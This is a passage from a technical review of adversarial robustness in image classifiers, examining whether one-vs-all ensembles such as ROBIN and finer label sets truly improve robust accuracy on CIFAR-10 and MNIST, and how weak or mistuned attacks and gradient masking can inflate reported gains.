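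It is also unclear whether real networks with finer labels are more robust because they avoid averaging. Finer labels might produce better features for some other reason, or reduce ordinary errors. To separate these explanations, researchers could train a ResNet on coarse labels with Min and Vidal's neurons in its last layers. If robustness rose as much as it does with finer labels, averaging in those layers would probably be what makes networks with coarse labels less robust.

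### An experiment that would decide it

The most direct test would train four networks that differ only in their labels (coarse or fine) and their training (standard or adversarial). All four should have the same architecture and training pictures, and answer the same coarse question. Several design choices matter:

- **Grouping.** The test should cover one class against nine, five against five, and animals against vehicles. With five training runs of each network, this would take 60 networks, a third of the number that Qian and colleagues trained for their adversarial experiment.
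- **Merging.** The fine-label networks should add up probabilities within each group, as in Theorem 4.7. Scoring the same networks again with summed raw scores would show how much the result depends on the rule.
- **Attack.** The attacker should maximise the gap between the merged scores of the wrong and right groups, which avoids the gradient masking that very large scores can cause. A separate attack on each fine class outside the right group would catch perturbations that this misses. A picture should count as robust only if all the attacks fail.
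- **Budgets.** They should start well below the usual ones, because networks with standard training have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255. The median size of the smallest successful perturbation would allow a comparison across all four networks.
- **Class balance.** For one class against nine, robust accuracy should be separate for the two sides, so that a larger "other" region can't pass for robustness.

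If finer labels help under standard training and hurt under adversarial training for all three groupings, both sets of findings are right and the training method explains why they differ. If finer labels hurt only when one class is set against the other nine, the size of the merged class is the more likely cause. If their advantage under standard training disappears under the stronger attack, the results of Sanyal and colleagues and Li and colleagues came from the attacks they used or how they merged the scores.

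Tests should also vary the size of the training set. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* found that, on clean pictures, fine labels worked better than coarse ones when the training set was small but worse when it was large. This happened on all four of its real datasets. A test at only one size could therefore show an effect of finer labels that reverses at another.

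## How is a multiclass model built from binary ones, and how much robustness does it gain?

A network that separates dogs from everything else cannot label a picture as a cat or an airplane. Qian and colleagues therefore trained one binary network per class and combined their outputs, so that they could use the apparent robustness of two-label networks on a ten-class task. They call the combined model ROBIN (RObust BINary Aggregation) and each binary network in it an arm.

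ROBIN is not automatically as robust as its arms. It again has ten possible answers, so an attacker can change a "dog" prediction by lowering the dog arm's score, raising any other arm's score, or doing a little of both.

### Ten arms and one prediction

For CIFAR-10, the procedure has four steps:

1. Make ten copies of the training set and relabel each for one class. In the dog copy, every dog gets the label 1 and every other picture the label 0.
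2. Train a separate network on each copy with adversarial training. At each update, run ten steps of PGD against that arm alone.
3. Fill each training batch with equal numbers of positive and negative pictures.
4. To classify a new picture, run all ten arms and predict the class whose arm gives the highest score.

The third step balances the batches because only one picture in ten is a dog. A random batch of 128 would contain about 13 dogs. A balanced one contains 64, so each dog picture appears nine times as often as each non-dog picture. Qian and colleagues balanced the batches for CIFAR-10 but not for MNIST.

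Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1, and a dog picture gets 0.85 from the dog arm, 0.40 from the cat arm and less than 0.25 from the other eight. ROBIN predicts "dog". An attacker finds a perturbation that lowers the dog score to 0.55 and raises the cat score to 0.60. The prediction changes to "cat", although the dog arm on its own would still classify the picture as a dog. If the perturbation instead lowers the dog score to 0.35 and the cat score to 0.30, ROBIN still predicts "dog", although the dog arm on its own would no longer classify the picture as a dog.

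### Comparable scores

Picking the highest score only makes sense if 0.8 from the dog arm means the same as 0.8 from the cat arm. In an ordinary ten-class network, training compares the scores with each other on every picture. ROBIN trains its arms separately, without that comparison. If the cat arm is overconfident and gives 0.9 to pictures that are cats only 60% of the time, its score will still be higher than a 0.8 from a dog arm that is right 80% of the time at that score.

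The usual remedy is calibration, which turns each score into an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out that this also puts the scores of different classifiers on the same scale. Calibration doesn't completely fix one-vs-all models, because, as *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) notes, their class probabilities don't add up to 1. Dividing each calibrated score by the sum of all the scores makes them add up to 1, but *CalArena* (2026) warns that correcting each class separately may distort the classes' probabilities relative to one another.

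Qian and colleagues don't describe any calibration, but they give every arm the same architecture and training settings, which should help keep the scores comparable.

Balanced batches change the scores as well, though on CIFAR-10 this should be harmless. Let p be the true probability that a picture shows a dog, and q the score of an ideal arm trained on balanced batches. If dogs make up a share s of the data, then

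$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1-s}{s}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With s = 10%, the factor is 9, so a picture with a 25% chance of being a dog gets a score of 0.75. All ten classes have the same share, so every binary classifier inflates its scores in the same way and their order doesn't change.

When classes differ in size, the order can change. For a class that makes up 1% of the data, the factor is 99. Suppose a picture has a 60% chance of belonging to a class that makes up 10% of the data and a 30% chance of belonging to the 1% class. The ideal balanced scores are then 0.93 and 0.98, so the model picks the less likely class. Anyone who applies ROBIN to a dataset with rare classes would have to correct for this.

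### One perturbation against all the arms

Each arm is trained against perturbations made for it alone, but an attacker on the full model has to submit a single image that all ten arms see.

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how these two situations are related. They studied boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small sets of yes-or-no questions about single pixel values, but this part of their argument applies to networks too. Let $F_c$ be the arm for class c, and let $y_c$ be 1 if the picture belongs to that class and −1 otherwise. Without an attacker, the total loss is a sum with one term per arm, so training the arms separately is the same as training them together. With an attacker, it is not, because

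$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{c=1}^{K} L\big(y_c F_c(x+\delta)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{c=1}^{K}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(y_c F_c(x+\delta)\big)$$

The left side is the worst case when all arms share one perturbation. Separate training minimizes the right side, where the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each arm.

For example, a model might have a dog arm and a cat arm, and face two possible perturbations. The first perturbation gives the dog arm a loss of 2.0 and the cat arm a loss of 0.2. The second gives them 0.3 and 1.5. A real attacker must choose one, and the first causes the higher total loss, 2.2. Separate training counts each arm's worst case, 2.0 and 1.5, for a total of 3.5.

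Separate training is therefore conservative. If every arm stays on the correct side of its own boundary under its own worst perturbation, then under any shared perturbation the right arm scores above one half and all the others score below it, so the prediction cannot change. But the arms are also trained to withstand combinations of failures that no single perturbation could cause, which may use up capacity or reduce clean accuracy without making the combined model more robust.

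To check a finished model, Andriushchenko and Hein go back to the shared perturbation. The prediction y is safe if and only if

$$\min_{c\neq y}\;\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\big[F_y(x+\delta)-F_c(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

This takes one search for each wrong class, and each search involves only two arms. Suppose that perturbations within the budget can lower the dog arm's output to 1 and raise the cat arm's to 2. Checking the arms separately gives no guarantee, since 2 exceeds 1. But if the dog output is still 4 when the cat output reaches 2, and the cat output is −1 when the dog output falls to 1, dog leads by 2 in both cases, and the picture may well be safe. Qian and colleagues believe that ROBIN benefits from something like this, because perturbations that fool one arm mostly don't affect the others.

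On CIFAR-10, one-vs-all trees trained this way had 41.5% clean accuracy and 25.3% robust accuracy at 8/255. Those figures are low compared with those of neural networks, but the robust accuracy is guaranteed against every perturbation within the budget. Andriushchenko and Hein did not train a version on shared perturbations, so their experiments don't show how much the extra caution lowers accuracy.

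A similar simplification appears in boosting, which trains networks one after another and gives more weight to the pictures that earlier ones got wrong. Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021), in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, first define a separate loss for each wrong class. If an attacker can turn a dog into a cat but not into an airplane, the loss is 1 for cat and 0 for airplane. Computing these losses takes K − 1 searches per picture, or 999 on ImageNet. Their "one-vs-all" loss depends only on whether any perturbation changes the right answer, so it takes one search, but in the example it is 1 for airplane too. Because it is never smaller than the loss for a single wrong class, a network that does well on it also does well on the per-class losses.

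Abernethy and colleagues combine networks that each choose among all K classes, so despite the name, their work does not test ROBIN's design. It resembles ROBIN in replacing the exact robust loss with a larger one that is easier to handle.

Separate perturbations are convenient, and they may also be better for training. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) trained models in which each class has a string of bits and one binary network predicts each bit. With their 16-bit strings, an attacker may need to fool only four of the 16 networks, so a perturbation aimed at the whole model leaves many networks training on changes that don't challenge them. Philippon and Gagné report that adversarial training combines well with these models when each network gets its own perturbations. The same reasoning applies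 to ROBIN, where a successful attack may involve only one or two of the ten arms.

This may also explain some of ROBIN's robustness. If finer labels do harm because training attacks target the wrong boundaries, ROBIN would avoid the problem, because its dog arm trains on cat images perturbed towards "dog", its airplane arm on cat images perturbed towards "airplane", and so on. A single ten-class network trained on the same variety of attacks might also improve, but Qian and colleagues did not test this.

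Binary questions don't strictly need separate networks either. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, trained a single network with K outputs $z_1, \dots, z_K$ on the loss

$$-z_y + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\left(1+e^{z_k}\right)$$

which is the sum of K binary losses, one for each question "does the picture belong to class k?". They used it only for pictures on which the right class barely led or was behind, and kept the ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. The resulting network was more robust under AutoAttack than one with ordinary adversarial training.

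Kanai and colleagues' explanation is that the binary losses push the correct class's score further above the others. In a simplified model where training can change the scores directly, this lead eventually grows to twice what cross-entropy gives. As they acknowledge, a larger lead doesn't protect the model if the scores also become more sensitive to the input, so the AutoAttack result is better evidence. It suggests that one-vs-all training can help even when a single network handles all the binary tasks and is attacked with a single perturbation.

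### The gains under adversarial training

Qian and colleagues compared ROBIN with a single ten-class network that had the same architecture as each of ROBIN's arms and was trained with the same settings. In both training and testing, the perturbation budgets were 0.5 in l2 and 8/255 in l-infinity for CIFAR-10, and 2.0 in l2 and 25/255 in l-infinity for MNIST. For ROBIN, they tried three ways of aiming each attack and report the result of the strongest. Each cell lists the single network first and ROBIN second.

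| Dataset and network | Norm | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 10-step PGD | Robust accuracy, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small CNN | l2 | 74.3% / 75.8% | 47.5% / 55.5% | 47.9% / 65.6% |
| CIFAR-10, small CNN | l-infinity | 63.3% / 58.5% | 30.6% / 33.8% | 43.5% / 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | l2 | 89.0% / 86.9% | 61.7% / 63.6% | 65.3% / 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | l-infinity | 76.6% / 80.5% | 43.7% / 44.8% | 51.1% / 63.8% |
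| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | l2 | 90.6% / 88.3% | 61.4% / 63.7% | 65.9% / 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | l-infinity | 80.7% / 84.7% | 44.4% / 46.1% | 62.0% / 61.4% |
| MNIST, small CNN | l2 | 98.1% / 97.5% | 73.0% / 74.7% | 90.4% / 93.4% |
| MNIST, small CNN | l-infinity | 99.2% / 99.1% | 95.8% / 95.9% | 98.6% / 98.8% |

Under PGD, ROBIN is ahead in every row. Its lead is 8 points for the small convolutional network (CNN) in l2, but only 1.1 to 2.3 points for the ResNets. With 20 PGD steps instead of 10, most results barely change, but ROBIN's lead for ResNet-50 in l-infinity drops from 1.7 points to 0.8.

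ROBIN's largest lead on a ResNet, 12.7 points, and its only deficit, 0.6 points, are both in the Carlini-Wagner column and deserve little weight. The PGD column is the better guide, because PGD fooled more pictures than Carlini-Wagner in every row, by 19 points for ROBIN with ResNet-18 in l-infinity. The l-infinity result on MNIST also means little, because the budget is about a third of the 0.3 that Andriushchenko and Hein use and both models are already near 96%.

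With the ResNets, ROBIN's accuracy on clean images falls by about 2 points in l2 and rises by about 4 in l-infinity. The l2 loss is roughly as large as ROBIN's l2 gain on attacked images.

Some of ROBIN's gain in clean accuracy in l-infinity comes from balancing the batches. Qian and colleagues also report results for ROBIN without balancing, using ResNet-18 trained at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 76.0%, slightly below the single network's, and balancing raised it to 80.5%. But balancing lowered robust accuracy from 46.5% to 44.8%, which reduced ROBIN's lead over the single network from 2.8 points to 1.1. In l2 at a budget of 0.5, balancing raised both clean and robust accuracy by about a point.

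### How large is a gain of two points?

The test set has 10,000 pictures, so 1.9 points is 190 pictures. If the two models' errors were independent, the random choice of test pictures could produce a difference of about 1.4 points either way. Both models were tested on the same pictures, so the effect is smaller here. Training also involves chance, and Qian and colleagues give only one figure per model. However, they list a ResNet-18 trained at an l2 budget of 1.0 twice, with 62.9% robust accuracy in one place and 61.7% in another. These are presumably two training runs of the same design, and they differ by about as much as ROBIN's smallest lead on a ResNet. Still, all six CIFAR-10 comparisons point the same way, which would rarely happen by chance alone.

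Training settings can matter more than either. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) found that robust accuracy is more sensitive to them than clean accuracy is. In *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), changing only the weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, moved one CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy between 48.3% and 54.1%. The best value there was 0.0005, which Qian and colleagues also used, so their choice of weight decay probably didn't handicap the single network. The best value for a binary arm could be different, so ROBIN might do better than they report.

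### With TRADES and MART

Qian and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 versions of both models with two variants of adversarial training. TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), minimizes the loss on the clean picture plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed pictures. MART, from Zou, Wang and colleagues' *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, makes that penalty larger when the network gives the correct class a low probability, and adds a term that favors a large gap in probability between the correct class and the wrong ones.

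| Training | Norm | Clean accuracy, single / ROBIN | Robust accuracy, single / ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | l2 | 87.1% / 86.0% | 63.0% / 64.9% |
| TRADES | l-infinity | 83.3% / 79.3% | 44.7% / 46.7% |
| MART | l2 | 84.1% / 85.3% | 62.7% / 63.0% |
| MART | l-infinity | 75.5% / 76.1% | 44.3% / 44.8% |

With TRADES, ROBIN gains about 2 points, and in l-infinity it loses 4 points of clean accuracy. With MART, the gains of 0.3 and 0.5 points are too small to distinguish from chance. ROBIN also does no better with MART than with plain adversarial training, which gave it 63.6% and 44.8%. One reason may be that MART's extra term adds little with two classes, because a lead over the only wrong class is the same as a high probability for the right one. Qian and colleagues suspect that a loss designed for binary arms would work better.

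The MART figures may also be too high for both models. Kanai and colleagues found MART more robust than plain adversarial training under PGD but less robust under AutoAttack.

The TRADES comparison has a bigger problem, which is the weight on the penalty. Qian and colleagues set it to 1 and say that tuning could improve the results. The recommended value for CIFAR-10 is 6, according to *SORA* (2026), a later paper on adversarial training. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* reports what the weight does to a single ResNet-18 at almost the same l-infinity budget:

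| Weight on the penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 5 adds 6 points of robust accuracy, three times what ROBIN adds. The single network with a weight of 5 also beats ROBIN with a weight of 1, by 2.4 points on clean pictures and 3.9 on attacked ones. The two papers' training procedures differ, so these margins are approximate. ROBIN might gain just as much from a higher weight, but it is unknown whether it would keep its 2-point lead.

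### Budgets above and below the one used in training

Qian and colleagues also attacked ResNet-18 models with budgets other than the one they had trained on. ROBIN's lead in percentage points, with balanced batches, was as follows:

| Training budget | Clean pictures | Half the training budget | Training budget | Twice the training budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2, 0.5 | −1.0 | not tested | +2.2 | +5.9 |
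| l2, 1.0 | −2.1 | −1.4 | +1.9 | +5.9 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | −2.4 | not tested | +0.5 | +5.5 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | +3.9 | +3.0 | +1.1 | not tested |

In three of the four rows, ROBIN is less accurate than the single network on clean pictures but more accurate under stronger attacks. In the last row, it is ahead throughout. After training at an l2 budget of 1.0, ROBIN is still behind at a test budget of 0.5, with 76.5% against 77.9%. Its lead shrinks again once the attacks succeed on nearly every picture. After training at 0.5, the lead peaks at 8.7 points for a test budget of 2.0 and falls to 2.2 points at 3.0, where ROBIN has 4.0% robust accuracy and the single network 1.8%.

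The l2 figures in this experiment don't match the main results, though the l-infinity figures at 8/255 do. The single network trained and tested at an l2 budget of 0.5 has 75.0% robust accuracy here and 61.7% in the main results. ROBIN has 77.2% here and 63.6% in the main results. Qian and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. A difference in attacks could explain only part of it, because the single network's clean accuracy also differs, at 91.5% here and 89.0% in the main results. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the level of robustness, because ROBIN leads by about 2 points at the l2 training budget in both sets of results.

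Training an ordinary network on larger perturbations also produces a lead that grows at larger attack budgets. At every attack budget tested, the single network trained at an l2 budget of 1.0 is more robust than ROBIN trained at 0.5. Its accuracy is 61.7% against ROBIN's 56.5% at an attack budget of 1.0, and 28.1% against 21.1% at 2.0, but its clean accuracy is 1.5 points lower. When ROBIN is also trained at 1.0, it is more robust than the single network at attack budgets of 1.0 and above, but its clean accuracy falls to 86.9%, compared with 89.0% for the single network.

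## Is the gain real, or are the attacks on the combined model too weak?

With the ResNets, ROBIN's robust accuracy under 10-step PGD is 1.1 to 2.3 points higher than the single network's. Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the attack can miss perturbations that would fool the model, and the bound may be looser for one model than for the other. If the attacks missed such perturbations for an extra 2% of the pictures with ROBIN compared with the single network, that alone could produce the lead.

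### Why combined models are hard to attack

ROBIN's last step picks the arm with the highest score. A tiny change to the picture almost never changes which arm scores highest, so the gradient of this step is zero nearly everywhere and PGD cannot use it. An attacker has to replace the step with a smooth function of the ten scores, and the attack will be weak if that function is a poor substitute.

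The arms can also saturate when their raw scores are very large. A binary classifier turns its raw score z into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which has slope p(1 − p). From about z = 17, a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds this slope to zero. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found this problem in networks that tell filled from empty bubbles on ballot papers. For one ResNet-20, the first PGD gradient was exactly zero on all 1,000 images they tried, although the network had no defence. They solved the problem with a loss based on the difference between the raw scores. AutoAttack has a similar loss, but it divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so they had to modify it for two classes.

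Saturation is probably less of a risk for ROBIN's CIFAR-10 arms than for the MNIST arms, because CIFAR-10 is a harder task and adversarial training usually makes networks less confident.

An attack designed for one network may also fail against several. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, point out that a perturbation aimed at the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, studied defences that pick one of several networks at random for each picture. Suppose there are two networks, and each is fooled by a perturbation of length 1 in its own direction, with the two directions perpendicular. An attacker allowed a perturbation of length 1.2 can fool either network. But PGD on the average loss moves diagonally, which gives only 0.85 in each direction, and fools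 neither. One defence of this kind beat a single adversarially trained network by about 15 points under PGD, but did worse than that network under an attack that Dbouk and Shanbhag designed for the defence.

This particular failure doesn't affect ROBIN, because ROBIN compares the scores of its arms. Moving 0.85 in each direction lowers the dog score and raises the cat score, together closing the gap by 1.7. Using the whole budget on one arm closes it by only 1.2.

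### The attacks on ROBIN

Qian and colleagues report the strongest of three attacks:

- BEST ARM attacks each of the ten arms separately and succeeds if any of the ten perturbed pictures makes ROBIN wrong.
- TOP 2 attacks the two arms with the highest scores together, stepping along the average of their gradients.
- SOFTMAX converts the ten scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and attacks ROBIN as if it were one ten-class network.

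They also tested whether perturbations made for the single ten-class network transfer to ROBIN. The table shows ROBIN's robust accuracy with ResNet-18 arms trained at an l2 budget of 0.5 or an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Attack | l2, 0.5 | l2, 1.0 | l-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFTMAX | 63.6% | 34.0% | 44.8% |
| BEST ARM | 67.4% | 38.4% | 46.7% |
| TOP 2 | 69.4% | 46.3% | 49.9% |
| Transfer, untargeted | 77.6% | 64.4% | 63.5% |
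| Transfer, targeted at ROBIN's second-highest arm | 81.8% | 70.4% | 72.6% |

The single network has 61.7% robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5. If TOP 2 had been the only attack, ROBIN would have appeared to lead by 7.7 points. BEST ARM reduces the lead to 5.7 points and SOFTMAX reduces it to 1.9. A better attack might reduce it further, but might also lower the single network's accuracy.

TOP 2 may be weak because it gives the two arms the wrong weights. Take the earlier dog picture, with 0.85 from the dog arm and 0.40 from the cat arm. If TOP 2 uses the gradient of each arm's own cross-entropy loss, the dog arm's raw score gets a weight of 0.15 and the cat arm's a weight of 0.40, so the attack mostly raises the cat score. For SOFTMAX, with scores $s_c$ and probabilities $p_c$, the gradient is

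$$\nabla L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla s_y + \sum_{c \neq y} p_c\,\nabla s_c$$

The weights on the wrong arms add up to $1 - p_y$, which is also the weight on the right arm, so lowering the right arm's score counts as much as raising all the wrong arms' scores together.

Even equal weights don't help if one arm's gradient is much larger than the other's. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes this problem in single networks, where the gradient of one term in the attacker's loss can outweigh the other's. An attack that explores the two terms separately lowered measured robust accuracy by more than 6 points on four defences, and by more than 10 on a fifth, compared with an attack using AutoAttack's score-difference loss. ROBIN's arms train separately, so nothing keeps their gradients similar in size.

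Differentiable models can still mask gradients, so SOFTMAX's differentiability does not rule out masking, as Qian and colleagues claim it does. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable models, and mentions an earlier defence in which an extra log-softmax step caused it. SOFTMAX could also mask gradients if it takes the arms' probabilities as input instead of their raw scores, and the ROBIN paper does not specify which it uses. An arm's probability p changes with its raw score at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an arm at 0.5 but only 0.001 for an arm at 0.001. An arm that starts low would then have almost no influence on the attack, even if a small perturbation could raise its probability quickly.

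The Carlini-Wagner results are another sign of weak attacks. For ROBIN with ResNet-18 in l-infinity, Carlini-Wagner left robust accuracy 19 points higher than PGD did. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100-step PGD in l-infinity on 15 published CIFAR-10 networks, once with cross-entropy and once with the Carlini-Wagner loss. On 14 of them, robust accuracy with the Carlini-Wagner loss was between 2.7 points lower and 1.0 point higher than with cross-entropy. On the other network, which had masked gradients, the Carlini-Wagner loss cut robust accuracy from 79% to 40%. Since the largest increase was 1.0 point, ROBIN's 19-point increase suggests that the attack's settings were wrong. Croce and Hein list badly tuned attacks among the most common errors in evaluating defences.

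The transfer results greatly overestimate ROBIN's robustness. At an l2 budget of 0.5, perturbations made for the single network leave 77.6% robust accuracy, 14 points more than the SOFTMAX attack leaves. The transfer results still help check for gradient masking. If perturbations made without ROBIN's gradients had worked better than SOFTMAX, the gradients would have been suspect.

Two other checks also make severe gradient masking in ROBIN unlikely. Doubling the number of PGD steps hardly changed its l2 results, and its robust accuracy falls to 4% at an l2 budget of 3.0, whereas the ballot networks kept some robust accuracy however large the perturbation. However, none of these checks could detect an error of two points. Qian and colleagues also don't report whether attacks with many steps beat attacks with one, or whether gradient attacks beat those without gradients, as *Gradient Masking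 and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) says they should.

### Gradient alignment

Qian and colleagues explain ROBIN's robustness by the directions of its arms' gradients. Each arm's loss has a gradient with respect to the picture, which points in the direction that harms this arm most. For two gradients a and b, the cosine similarity is

$$\mathrm{CS}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

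It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The coherence of ROBIN at a picture is the highest cosine similarity between the gradient of the right arm and that of any other arm:

$$\max_{j \neq y}\; \mathrm{CS}(\nabla L_y, \nabla L_j)$$

ROBIN with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has an average coherence of about 0.2, much lower than that of five ordinary ten-class networks trained independently. Qian and colleagues conclude that an attacker can rarely influence several arms at once.

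The geometry doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Suppose a perturbation of length 1 can lower the dog score by g or raise the cat score by g, and that the cosine similarity of the two directions is c. The best joint direction is the sum of the two gradients, and along it the gap between the scores closes at the rate

$$\sqrt{g^2 + g^2 + 2g^2c} = g\sqrt{2+2c}$$

An attacker who follows only the dog arm's gradient lowers the dog score at rate g and raises the cat score at rate cg, so the dog score falls relative to the cat score at rate g(1 + c).

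| Cosine similarity c | Joint attack | Attack on one arm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00g | 2.00g | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.55g | 1.20g | 1.29 |
| 0 | 1.41g | 1.00g | 1.41 |

Low alignment does force the attacker to use a larger perturbation, 1.29 times as long at c = 0.2 as at c = 1 to close the same gap. But the attacker can still influence both arms, and a joint attack gains most over a single-arm attack when the gradients are nearly perpendicular. If SOFTMAX is only slightly better than BEST ARM, as Qian and colleagues emphasise, that does not match what low alignment predicts.

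Interpolating between the reported budgets suggests that SOFTMAX does about as much damage with an l2 budget of 0.67 as BEST ARM does with 0.75, a ratio of 1.13 instead of the predicted 1.29. The arms' gradients may differ in size, which would lower the predicted ratio to 1.09 if one were half as large as the other. Or SOFTMAX may not find the best joint direction, in which case ROBIN is less robust than it looks.

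Coherence also doesn't measure the size of the gradients or the lead of the right arm, which matter as much as the gradients' direction. With a lead of 1, g = 1 and c = 0.2, the distance to the boundary is 1/1.55, or 0.65. A model with the same lead but smaller, perfectly aligned gradients (g = 0.7, c = 1) is more robust, because its distance to the boundary is 1/1.4, or 0.71.

ROBIN's lead in the robustness tests is over a single ten-class network, so explaining it would require computing the same cosine between the dog and cat scores inside that network. The comparison with five ten-class networks is also not the relevant one, because the dog arm and the cat arm perform different tasks. The five networks all perform the same task, so the same perturbation can be expected to harm all of them.

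As further evidence, Qian and colleagues report that the BEST ARM and SOFTMAX attacks succeed on mostly the same pictures. On ResNet-18 in l2, BEST ARM succeeded on 3,263 pictures and SOFTMAX on 3,641, with 3,259 in common. These totals match the robust accuracies of 67.4% and 63.6% on 10,000 test pictures, so they appear to include the roughly 1,310 pictures that ROBIN gets wrong without any perturbation. Excluding those, BEST ARM succeeded on about 1,953 pictures and SOFTMAX on about 2,331, with about 1,949 in common.

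SOFTMAX therefore fooled the model on 382 pictures where BEST ARM failed, which is 16% of SOFTMAX's real successes. Nearly all of BEST ARM's successes are also among SOFTMAX's, as expected, because any two attacks tend to succeed on the pictures nearest to a boundary. A picture should count as robust only if every attack on it fails, but the ROBIN paper reports only the single strongest attack. Combining these two attacks picture by picture adds only four failures to SOFTMAX's total.

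### Other combined models under stronger attacks

Low gradient alignment can be a form of masking. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu) tested several defences that average the outputs of three to eight networks, including GAL, which trains the networks to have poorly aligned gradients. With eight networks and an l-infinity budget of 0.01, GAL's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.3%. AutoAttack lowered it to 37.5%, and an attack designed for such models lowered it to 27.4%. With three networks, robust accuracy fell from 19.5% to 0.5%.

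Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when an attack averages them. The attack in *MORA* weights each network by how much a change in its output would change the combined output. The attack can fool the combined model while most of the networks are still right.

These networks had no ordinary adversarial training, so ROBIN should not do as badly. Yu, Gao and Xu also attacked adversarially trained versions of another defence, Dverge, at a budget of 0.03. Switching from 500 steps of PGD to the strongest attack lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points when the model averaged its networks' probabilities, and by 17 points when it took a majority vote of three networks. The rule for combining the outputs can therefore hide more weakness than the networks themselves do.

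A later defence shows that AutoAttack alone may overstate robustness. The defence combines predictions from several layers of a network given noisy copies of each picture at different resolutions. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, replaced the defence's combination rule with a plain average, attacked this version and tried the resulting pictures on the original. Robust accuracy fell to 32.6%, compared with 54.0% under a long PGD attack, and more tuning lowered it to 11%. This was also a transfer attack, but from a close copy of the defence instead of a separately trained network.

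ROBIN has no random noise, its combination rule is simple, and its arms are adversarially trained, so its accuracy is unlikely to collapse on this scale under stronger attacks. However, a much smaller drop can erase a two-point lead.

### A present-day evaluation

ROBIN is easier to attack thoroughly than most combined models because one search per wrong class is enough, as in Andriushchenko and Hein's check of a finished model. In contrast, Perdomo and Singer prove that finding the best perturbation against many classifiers at once is NP-hard in general, even for linear ones. Each of the nine attacks on ROBIN should maximise the raw score of one wrong arm minus that of the right arm. Using raw scores avoids saturation, and scaling the two gradients to a similar size in some runs would guard against imbalance. TOP 2 comes closest to this, but it tries only one wrong arm.

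Evaluations should also run AutoAttack on the ten raw scores. Its score-difference loss works on them without modification, and one of its four attacks needs no gradients. AutoAttack misses little on ordinary adversarially trained networks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) combined 17 attacks and lowered the robust accuracy AutoAttack had measured for the leading CIFAR-10 models by less than one point.

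The attack needs testing as well. Zhang and colleagues recommend retraining the model's last layer so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial perturbation nearby. An adequate attack should then succeed every time, but the original evaluation of the multi-resolution defence passed only 60% of these tests. Zhang and colleagues' own first attack was too strong, because a bug allowed perturbations larger than the budget. They now save the perturbed pictures and check them with a separate program.

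Testing models at a single perturbation budget can also mislead. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the l2 ranking when the budget changed. They prefer attacks that search for the shortest successful perturbation, and they compare models by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget. This area equals the average length of the shortest successful perturbation, where images the model already misclassifies have length zero.

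We can estimate the area from the five l2 budgets between 0 and 3.0 that Qian and colleagues tested. After training at 0.5, it is about 1.27 for ROBIN and 1.12 for the single network, a lead of 14%. After training at 1.0, it is about 1.49 and 1.40, a lead of 7%. ROBIN looks better on this measure than when tested only at the training budget. But training the single network at 1.0 instead of 0.5 adds about 0.28 to its area, almost twice the 0.15 gained by switching to ROBIN and still training at 0.5.

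### Would a gain of one to three points survive?

Stronger attacks would lower both models' accuracy, so the lead depends on how far each falls. The 20 single CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues tested give a rough idea of how much accuracy usually drops when AutoAttack replaces 100-step PGD. For the five networks tested in l2 at a budget of 0.5, the drop was 0.1 to 1.2 points. For the 15 tested in l-infinity at 8/255, it was 1.2 to 3.4 points for 13 networks, and 8 and 39 points for the other two.

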